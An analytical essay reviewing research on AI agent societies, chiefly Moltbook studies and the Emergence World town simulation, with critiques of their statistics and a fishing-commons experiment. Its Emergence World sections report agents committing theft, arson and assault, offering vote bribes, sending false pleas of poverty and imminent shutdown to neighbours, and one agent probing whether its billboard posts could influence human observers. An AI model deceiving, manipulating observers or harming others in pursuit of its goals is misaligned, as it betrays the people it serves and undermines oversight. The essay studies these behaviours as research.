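Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. The owner can give the agent "skills", which are text files with instructions for particular tasks. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist.

Moltbook is one of these skills, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function*. After an owner installs it, the agent adds a step to its own checklist to download Moltbook's latest instruction file and follow it. At each heartbeat, the agent looks at its feed, may write a comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. The owner has to confirm the agent by email and with a post on X, but doesn't have to do anything after that.

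Moltbook's operators can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file. The owner of a human social network doesn't have such direct control over its users. The instructions also encouraged agents to take part and be friendly, which accounts for some of their sociable behaviour.

Lee and colleagues point out that no one can tell from public posts whether an agent made its own decision or followed its owner's prompt. They regard Moltbook as good evidence about large-scale interaction, but weak evidence that agents act autonomously or have their own objectives.

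### Measuring socialisation

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for changes in individual agents. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, excluding changes that would have happened anyway or that come from outside events. Their data cover 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February.

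A language model converted each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. This made it possible to measure the distance between two posts or two groups of posts.

To test whether agents adapted to feedback, Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group, they picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the successful ones and further from the unsuccessful ones:

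net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts.

Suppose an agent's posts start at a distance of 0.30 from both the best posts and the worst. In the next group, the distance from the worst rises to 0.34 and the distance from the best falls to 0.25. Net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09, so the agent has moved towards the kind of post that earned it votes.

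Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores at random among the posts. If agents learned from votes, they should make more progress with the real scores than with the shuffled ones. The two sets of results were almost identical, and both centred on zero.

In a second test, Li and colleagues checked whether agents' posts became more like the posts they commented on. They compared each post an agent commented on with the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones. The results were much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. They call this "interaction without influence".

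The random comparisons make these tests fairly careful, but they could still have missed some socialisation. The average author wrote about seven posts, so most agents had too few to be included. Commenting on one post is also only a slight influence on an agent. A person who comments on a post about chess may not write about chess any more often in their next 20 posts, and Li and colleagues didn't run the test on human users. Two accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote about 18% of all the comments. If they posted often enough to qualify, they could have dominated the partner test.

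Agents may also not have seen the feedback on their posts. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, until March the checklist did not include looking for replies to one's own posts. It is unclear how much the agents remembered. Li and colleagues list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents had no lasting memory between sessions. OpenClaw agents can keep notes in files, so an agent's memory probably depended on how its owner had set it up.

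Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The researchers conclude that the agents had no shared memory of who mattered. The invalid recommendations support this, but the lack of comments is weaker evidence, because only about a third of all posts on Moltbook received any comment in the week after 5 February.

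### Rewards and norms

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied about a million posts and 3.2 million comments from the platform's first month and found that agents responded strongly to rewards and enforced local norms.

For the reward test, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% for agents of middling popularity. They interpret this as a sign that upvotes encourage agents, especially popular ones, to post.

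They didn't compare these figures with chance. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, the average share that comes later is

(n − 1) / 2n,

which is 43% for an agent with seven posts and almost 50% for one with hundreds. Only the popular agents were clearly above this. They may have posted more because they were popular, but agents that keep posting also collect more votes. Early posts had a better chance of attracting attention, too. Around 5 February, the share of posts that received a comment fell from 90% to 32%. An agent's best post would therefore tend to come early, even if votes had no effect on it.

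Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their stated personality after their most upvoted post. But agents' writing became less like their stated personalities during their first week anyway. And 57% of the posts in the dataset were commands for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading digital tokens on Moltbook. These commands don't resemble any personality, so an agent that started "minting", or creating tokens, would seem to have drifted from its own even if votes had no influence.

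The evidence about norms is better. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 mbc-20 posts, 96% of all posts that day. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the commands. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the flood without receiving any of it.

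Disapproval of this kind is a mild form of norm enforcement. Agents could also downvote posts, a slightly stronger sanction, but they rarely did. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, compared with about 3.2 million upvotes. Feng and colleagues also don't show that anyone stopped minting because of the complaints.

The norm may not have emerged on Moltbook. Language models are trained on many complaints about spam, so an agent with a feed full of commands might object without having learned to do so from other agents. The same doubt applies to the recurring kinds of post that Feng and colleagues found in 130 of 189 communities and describe as norms. These are shared patterns, but they are norms only if members object when someone departs from them.

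### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used different data and measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | To 8 February | To 28 February |
| **Mass-produced posts** | Removed if repeated more than 1,000 times without variation | Kept |
| **Response to votes** | Do later posts resemble the successful ones? | Do agents post more, and do they drift from their personas? |
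| **Comparison with chance** | Shuffled scores | None for the vote tests |
| **Response to other agents** | Do later posts resemble a post the agent commented on? | Do agents object to spam? |

The minting wave peaked the day after Li and colleagues' data end, so they couldn't have seen most of the complaints. Both studies could also be right about how agents treat each other, because an agent can object to what is in its feed today without changing in the lasting way that socialisation requires. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Part of that difference may come from the topic, since political threads attract more insults, but it suggests that agents react to the post they are replying to.

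The studies do conflict on rewards, and Li and colleagues' result is more convincing because they compared it with chance. Running their shuffled test on the longer dataset would help.

### One-way replies

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the platform for longer, from its launch to 9 March. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found that few agents had anything like a relationship.

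One study of Moltbook drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first replied to the second. Of 1,151,825 links, 3.3% were reciprocal, meaning the second agent had also replied to the first at some point. The study cites figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. Other studies of Moltbook found between about 1% and 4%, including *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which reports 4.1%.

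Agents rarely held conversations either. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 86% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post. The typical Reddit thread, by comparison, has three levels of replies, according to figures cited in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026).

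The comparison with human platforms is loose. The 22% comes from Twitter and describes people who follow each other, which is easier than replying. Many Moltbook agents also soon became inactive. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped before the study ended, so a late reply would often have gone to an inactive agent. But *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit directly, also found much less back-and-forth on Moltbook, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

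In other ways, activity on the platform resembled that on human sites. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found that a few agents produced much of the activity, a few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time. These similarities don't require agents to know each other, since a feed that favours new or popular posts could produce most of them.

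Moltbook was also less open in practice. Agents could share material from anywhere on the internet, but of the 971,325 links they shared, nearly half went to clawhub.ai, a site in the platform's own ecosystem, and only 290 went to Wikipedia.

### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues suspected that the instruction files explained much of this. They found 41 old copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and identified six changes. They compared activity before and after each change.

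| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents for their first 24 hours | First-day actions per agent fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
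| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the spam rate nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

They conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. Upvoting is one of their main examples. The instructions had long recommended upvoting good contributions, yet 97% of comments had no upvotes. In March, upvoting became part of the checklist, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

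That is a very small rise, and the other changes don't fit the rule well. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion and the advice not to post just because time had passed were each only a sentence in a file, but large drops followed both. The checklist now put replying to comments on one's own posts first, yet agents took part in their own threads no more often than before. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after that change, so it may have needed longer to take effect. Even the limits on new agents are puzzling, because they allowed three posts on the first day and the average afterwards was 3.6.

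The effect of each change is also hard to isolate. Every agent had access to the new file at once, so there was no comparison group, and waves of spam rose and fell in the same weeks. Cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% of posts in the main community, and they would probably have declined after the minting wave even without a ban. The operators could have learned much more by giving a new file to a random half of the agents.

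The changes suggest that the instructions strongly affected how much agents did. They also make the low reciprocity harder to interpret, because for the first month the checklist didn't prompt agents to look for replies. People usually check for replies without being told, because they care what others think of what they wrote. Downes and colleagues think language models have no interests, so they would expect agents not to check unprompted.

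### Measuring who was posting

The pattern of replies is weaker evidence about agents if humans were writing or ordering many of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour. An agent should post at regular intervals when it follows its heartbeat, and at irregular times when a person tells it to post.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours. The squared differences from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71 hours. Dividing that by 4 gives a coefficient of about 0.18. For gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 hours, the average is about 5.9 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.2, so the coefficient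 is about 1.4.

Ning Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify.

But fully automatic agents can score above 1.0. The last two rows below show imaginary examples that post at every heartbeat.

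| Gaps between posts | Average gap | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours | 4 hours | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 hours | 5.9 hours | 1.4 |
| Twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, when the site was down | 5.9 hours | 1.4 |
| Ten gaps of 4 hours, then forty of half an hour | 1.2 hours | 1.2 |

Both situations arose during the two weeks Ning Li studied. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to the paper, and the method excludes gaps of less than a second but does not adjust for the outage. The instructions also changed from a four-hour to a half-hour heartbeat on 5 February, so an agent that followed them perfectly would have looked irregular.

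Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. They took this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. One performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. Their measure included comments and Ning Li's didn't, but the same limits apply to both. Irregular timing doesn't prove that a human was prompting an agent, and regular timing doesn't prove that no one was, since an owner could prompt an agent every morning at nine.

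### The shutdown as a check

Ning Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the measure. Moltbook shut down after a security breach, and owners had to log their agents in again when it reopened. In the first six hours after reopening, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Ning Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, as expected if the measure worked.

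Every agent needed its owner to log it in, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not who wrote the posts. The shutdown could also have produced the result by itself, because an agent that posted before it and soon after it has one very long gap in its record, which makes its timing look irregular. Agents that joined later don't have that gap.

The paper also gives two opposite accounts of which agents returned first. Elsewhere, Ning Li reports that 47.9% of agents were autonomous in the days after the restart, and explains that autonomous agents resumed before human operators had returned. The outage is a weak test if either order can count as support.

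Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. The paper's stated start and end times are 68 hours apart, not 44. They also imply that the site was offline for all of 2 February, when Li, Li and Zhou recorded nearly 20,000 active agents.

The shutdown therefore doesn't validate the measure, and the 15.3% and 54.8% figures are better evidence of how regularly agents posted than of who controlled them.

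Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on this measure. Ning Li recounts that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. The technology site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although some agents may have stopped only because their owners switched off their computers. They also found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. In one case, the same minting command appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

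Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But most of these accounts had no followers and used the default picture. Someone with many agents could have opened a separate account for each.

### Where the viral stories came from

Ning Li also traced six topics that had attracted attention, by searching for the earliest post containing certain keywords. The first agents to write about consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting, all had irregular timing. The first to post anti-human content had timing in the middle range. Li still attributes this topic to humans because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the restart. Talk of "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped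 their human with. The origin of the secret language remained unclear.

None of the topics started with an agent that Ning Li classified as autonomous. But the timing measure could classify only four of the six first authors, and only 15.3% of classifiable agents were autonomous. Four agents picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones. The topics' fall in popularity after the restart isn't strong evidence of human prompting either, because "my human" fell almost fourfold and Ning Li doesn't attribute that phrase to human prompting. Some of these topics may just have stopped being new.

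Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. His findings are a good reason not to treat the viral stories as evidence of emergence, even though the timing measure can't show that humans were behind them.

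Zhang and colleagues are more willing to call Crustafarianism emergent, though they acknowledge that agents may have been reproducing religious writing from their training data. Agents gave the religion five tenets, sacred texts and a lobster god, and its main community had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. To count as an institution, it would also need roles that outlast the agents who first filled them, and the posts alone don't show that it had such roles.

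### After the first weeks

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of agents active each day on Moltbook peaked at 33,790 on 11 February, and that agents were still publishing more than 17,000 posts a day in early March. This contradicts Ning Li's claim that the platform had largely wound down by 6 February. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a spokesperson praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Meta seems to have been at least as interested in helping agents find each other as in their conversations.

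*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers the longest stated period, 100 days up to 6 May. It examines how communities came to use distinct language and, as its title indicates, attributes this to attraction. That would mean agents gathered where others already wrote as they did, rather than changing to fit in. If so, communities on Moltbook could become distinct without socialising their members, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' results from the first two weeks.

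*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* described Moltbook as an existing platform in August, but it is unclear how active the platform is at the end of 2026. Most of the detailed findings date from its first six weeks, and for most of that time agents had no instruction to look for replies. Data from the spring and summer could show whether agents began to answer each other once the checklist made it their first priority.

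## Separating the effect of the environment from the effect of the model

The Moltbook data can't show whether agents ignored replies because of their instructions or their language models. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the environment and the model one at a time.

### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know why agents in a simulated fishing village rarely punish neighbours who take too many fish. The researcher runs one version of the village where catches are secret and another where a notice board lists them. Each version is run with model A and with model B, and the researcher counts how many of every 100 offences another agent punishes. The numbers below are invented.

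| Offences punished, out of 100 (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret catches** | 5 | 7 |
| **Public catches** | 10 | 60 |

An environment constrains a group if changing the environment but keeping the same model changes what the group does. Publishing the catches adds 53 punishments with model B but only 5 with model A, so secrecy constrains B a great deal and A hardly at all. The difference between these two effects, 48, is the *interaction*, which measures how much the environment's effect depends on the model. Comparing the models first gives the same figure, because switching from A to B adds 2 punishments when catches are secret and 50 when they are public.

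Only model B in the village with the notice board behaves noticeably differently, so a study that leaves out that combination can mislead. A researcher who studied only the village with secret catches would find the two models almost identical and might conclude that the choice of model doesn't matter. Another who studied both villages using only model A might conclude that the environment doesn't matter.

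Each number should also be an average over several runs. Agents that live together influence each other, and a fight between two can draw in the rest, so one run with ten agents is closer to one observation than to ten.

Few experiments combine different models with different environments. *TerraLingua* varied the world and the instructions, and the best-known experiment of 2026 varied only the model. The pilot with 540 agents combined three models with three sets of rules, but its agents couldn't affect each other.

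### Five copies of one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that the start-up Emergence AI built to study agents over weeks instead of hours. The researchers ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in particular places. The clock and weather follow New York's, and agents can read live news and search the web.

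An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. To recharge, the agent has to go home and spend credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, move credits, add a tool, create a new agent or permanently remove an existing one.

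Every town had the same ten characters in the same roles. In each of four towns, all ten ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* and cover punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
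| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | None after about four days | 183 | Few proposals, 55–85% in favour |
| **GPT-5-mini** | None after seven days | 2 | No votes |
| **Mixed** | 3 of 10 | 352 | Most votes of any town, 55–85% in favour |

The towns diverged quickly. On the first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back. Just over an hour later, a third agent stole Anchor's credits.

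Something besides crime must have contributed to the deaths in the Grok town. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in four days and the Gemini agents committed 683 in 15 days. Both rates are about 46 a day, yet all the Gemini agents survived. The GPT-5-mini agents did little of anything, including what they needed to do to stay alive, so their low crime total isn't evidence of restraint. Gizmodo reported that they made only two proposals.

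Emergence AI interprets the Claude town's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may exaggerate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had supported it, so up to three opponents might never have voted. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, as one would expect if voting usually stopped at six.

The Claude town, which had no crime, also had the most confirmed lies. An agent would tell several neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of these false appeals in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. They counted each message separately, so one lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and there were far fewer separate episodes.

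What agents said was also a poor guide to what they did in the Grok town, where they offered to buy votes about 25 times. Only two completed deals can be confirmed from the records of all five towns, and in one of them the agent that was paid returned the payment.

### What the designers put in every town

Akkil and colleagues gave agents tools for punching, theft and arson. Each tool's description called the act illegal or criminal, but the arson description also told agents to use the tool only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The prompt told agents that they had a need for influence, which they could restore by writing good blog posts or getting laws passed, but also by punching or intimidating someone, though it added that physical violence was criminal.

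Some of the roles also encouraged conflict. The designers told Anchor to use "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and told Blackbox to take what it could. The peaceful achievements came partly from instructions too. Flora, the agent that proposed the tax on inactivity, had instructions to push for taxes and to make doing nothing expensive. The constitution required agents to vote, so the Claude agents voted often partly because they were obeying it, and the GPT-5-mini agents broke the law by not voting.

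Every town had the same tools, roles and constitution, so these can't explain the differences between the towns. They do affect how to interpret those differences, because the agents received conflicting instructions and the models may have differed mainly in which ones they followed. The Claude agents gave more weight to the prohibitions, while the Grok agents gave more weight to the roles and the need for influence. This is a real difference between the models, but it is narrower than a difference in how violent they are.

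When towns run under identical rules, the model or chance must explain why one had more crime than another. But the amount of crime in any town also depends on the environment, since no model could have burned down a building without the arson tool. Akkil and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write, in defining their measure of crime, that a high count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". Elsewhere they are more careful and describe their results as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

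Running the same populations in a second version of the town, where punching didn't restore influence, could have shown how much the environment contributed. If crime had fallen sharply with Gemini and stayed at zero with Claude, that would have been an interaction between environment and model.

### Claude agents among other models

The mixed town comes closest to varying the environment, because each agent's environment includes the other agents. A Claude agent in the mixed town ran on the same model as before but had different neighbours.

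Emergence AI reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft when they shared an environment with agents running on other models. It calls this "normative drift" and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is one agent's behaviour on one day. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, lost its home to arson twice. On the tenth day, it threatened and twice stole from Flora, the Gemini agent responsible for the arson. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no offences.

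Kade performed 1,826 actions in the Claude town, none of them offences, and 4,122 in the mixed town. If the three offences had fallen at random among all these actions, they would all have been in the mixed town about a third of the time:

(4,122 / 5,948)³ ≈ 0.33.

The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no offences, which makes the comparison slightly stronger. But Kade's three acts were part of one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

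The change could well be real, but Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours. Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home. The model may always have had a tendency to retaliate that nothing in the peaceful town would have brought out. Researchers could test this by adding one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents. If the victims stole from the arsonist there too, provocation would be enough to explain the change.

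The change among Grok agents was much larger. Offences made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one.

| Model | Offences as a share of actions, own town | Offences as a share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' improvement to a law-abiding majority around them, but they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority" when they discuss the Claude agents. The first description fits their figures better, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the offences.

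A peaceful majority could have restrained the Grok agents simply by not hitting back, since much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation. But the agents' roles differed between the two towns as well as their neighbours. The Grok agents had all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed one, where Anchor's role, which encouraged confrontation, went to Gemini. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

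Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI links the change to the deaths of seven of the ten agents, which left only three to commit crimes. One of the seven, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as a last act of agency.

The counts for this town are also uncertain. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes, but the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237. The paper gives Flora's acts of arson as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The breakdown also includes Kade's threat, although intimidation doesn't count as a crime under the paper's definition.

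### How open the town was

Akkil and colleagues describe Emergence World as "not a sandbox" because its agents receive live weather and news and can search the internet, but in the same paper they write that internet access was "within sandboxed limits". Both descriptions make sense because outside events could reach the town, while the 60 most used tools include no way to send mail or spend money outside it. The agents' main way to affect the outside world was through the people watching. One agent, Mira, tried to find out whether its notices on the town's billboard could influence human observers.

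All five towns had live feeds, so the experiment can't show whether the feeds made any difference. Akkil and colleagues point out that they can switch the feeds off, so it would be easy to compare towns with and without them.

The voting system was also less powerful than its description suggests. Agents could in principle vote new members into existence, but none of the towns gained one. The mixed town approved a proposal to create an agent called Lux. A language model that carries out vote results marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter to the newcomer.

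Akkil and colleagues later listed a claim about Lux as confirmed misinformation in the town, because no agent called Lux existed. An agent that trusted the official record could have made that claim in good faith.

Writing laws was evidently easier for agents than changing what anyone could do. They added only two tools, one in the Claude town and one in the mixed town, and both were narrow aids to governance. The constitution, by contrast, grew by 32 articles in the Claude town, 15 in the mixed town and 12 in the Gemini town.

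### One run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that its general character stayed the same, but they publish figures for only one representative run of each. Without knowing how much the runs varied, readers can't tell how much of a difference is due to chance. If the general pattern did repeat, chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between no crimes and 683. The smaller differences, including the one in Kade's behaviour, are much less certain.

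Using cheap versions of the models kept down the cost of long runs. On the project's page, *Emergence World*, Emergence AI has announced a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. These runs would show whether the contrasts persist, but they would again vary only the models.

The town's makers see it as the best way to find out how AI may behave in the real world, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. But Chen and colleagues worry that systems built in simulations will fail elsewhere, and that concern applies here. So does the problem of leading prompts, which *The PIMMUR Principles* raises. The prompt in Emergence World tells agents that they live in "an agent civilization" with many secrets to uncover. An agent that handles invoices has no such story to act out and can't use physical violence to gain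 influence.

Akkil and colleagues argue that testing a model alone, or among copies of itself, may not reveal how it will behave among other models. This argument doesn't depend on the town being realistic, because a single clear case is enough to make the possibility worth checking. The change among the Grok agents may be such a case, but it doesn't show which changes to expect in an office or a market.

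### Scarce and plentiful fish

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied the environment as well as the model. They presented the study at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. Its simulated villagers share a lake, and each has to eat a fixed amount of fish every round. A villager catches more by putting in more effort or when the lake is fuller. If S fish are left after everyone has fished, the number at the start of the next round is

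S + r × S × (1 − S / K),

where K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. The lake produces the most new fish when it is half full, and the number is then rK / 4. Gupta and colleagues used a growth rate of 0.2 for a harsh environment and 0.6 for a rich one. In a lake that holds 300 fish, the villagers could therefore take at most 15 a round indefinitely in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one.

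The agents don't know this formula. Each round, they see how much effort others put in and how well they are doing, then choose their own effort. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish someone, revise their personal strategy, and propose and vote on a common policy. In most earlier games of this kind, the prompt explained the payoffs, so a model could have relied on strategies from its training data.

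Gupta and colleagues also varied the agents' initial beliefs. An altruistic agent might start with the sentence "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with advice to catch as much as possible while fish were abundant. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. They ran each combination of seven models, two environments and three kinds of group ten times, for a total of 420 runs. A run ended when the fish were nearly gone, when the first villager starved, or after 50 rounds.

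This table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounts for. The last row is the variation left after subtracting the other rows.

| Source of variation | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 6% | 28% |
| **Altruistic, mixed or selfish start** | 2% | 2% |
| **Interaction between model and start** | 11% | 4% |
| **Differences between runs of the same combination** | 81% | 66% |

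Chance differences between runs were by far the largest source of variation in both environments. Anyone comparing two models on one run each would often have judged the worse one better, which is a good reason to want more than one run per town from Emergence World.

In the harsh environment, the effect of the initial beliefs depended on the model. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while the smaller models exhausted the lake early regardless of their beliefs. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. The agents in the 540-agent pilot had made a similar mistake.

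Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with simple agents that copied the strategies of more successful neighbours. In the rich environment, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best because they had a wider range of strategies to choose from. Mixed groups of language models showed no consistent advantage. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the language models didn't copy strategies directly and tended to stay close to the beliefs they started with.

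### The environment's share

Gupta and colleagues analysed the two environments separately, so they don't report how much of the variation the environment explains. A single analysis of all 420 runs would estimate both that share and the interaction between environment and model.

Their results suggest an interaction between model and environment. The model explained 28% of the variation in the rich environment and only 6% in the harsh one. When fish were scarce, only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, clearly differed. When fish were plentiful, DeepSeek R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. The limit probably hid part of DeepSeek's advantage, so the model may matter even more in the rich environment than the 28% suggests.

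These percentages are shares of all the variation in each environment, including variation due to chance, so they don't show how many rounds the differences between models grew by. The models are also old, and the game has only one resource.

As a second change to the environment, Gupta and colleagues removed some of the ways agents could coordinate. They tested this with three of the models.

| What agents could use | Average survival |
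|---|---|
| **Neither the vote nor information about others** | 16.2 rounds |
| **Only information about others' success** | 17.6 rounds |
| **Only the vote on a common policy** | 27.1 rounds |

Voting on a common policy thus added about 11 rounds to the average, although the model stayed the same. The vote helped some models much more than others, which resembles the effect of the notice board in the invented village. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups running the other two models averaged 32.3. GPT-4o groups did better when they combined voting with learning from others.

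### Whether the environment is the binding limit

In Emergence World, changing the model while keeping the same environment apparently made a very large difference to crime, voting and survival. If the environment alone held agent societies back, the change should have made little difference. So the environment was not the only limit on those things, at least in that town and with those models.

The model was not necessarily the only limit. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what was needed to survive. A more capable model might have saved them, but so might a town where energy never ran out. If either change would have been enough, it makes little sense to ask whether the model or the environment was the real cause.

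Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that how much the model matters also depends on how harsh the environment is. When fish were scarce, most groups failed early whichever model they used, so the environment came closer to being the binding limit. When fish were plentiful, the models could differ more. If this holds more generally, giving agents richer environments will make the choice of model more important.

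Limits that come from the environment should affect every model in it. The clearest example in Emergence World is Lux, a new member the agents proposed. They won the vote and prepared a welcome, but the town failed to create Lux. A better model might have noticed sooner that Lux was missing, but Lux would still not have existed unless the model could repair the town's software.
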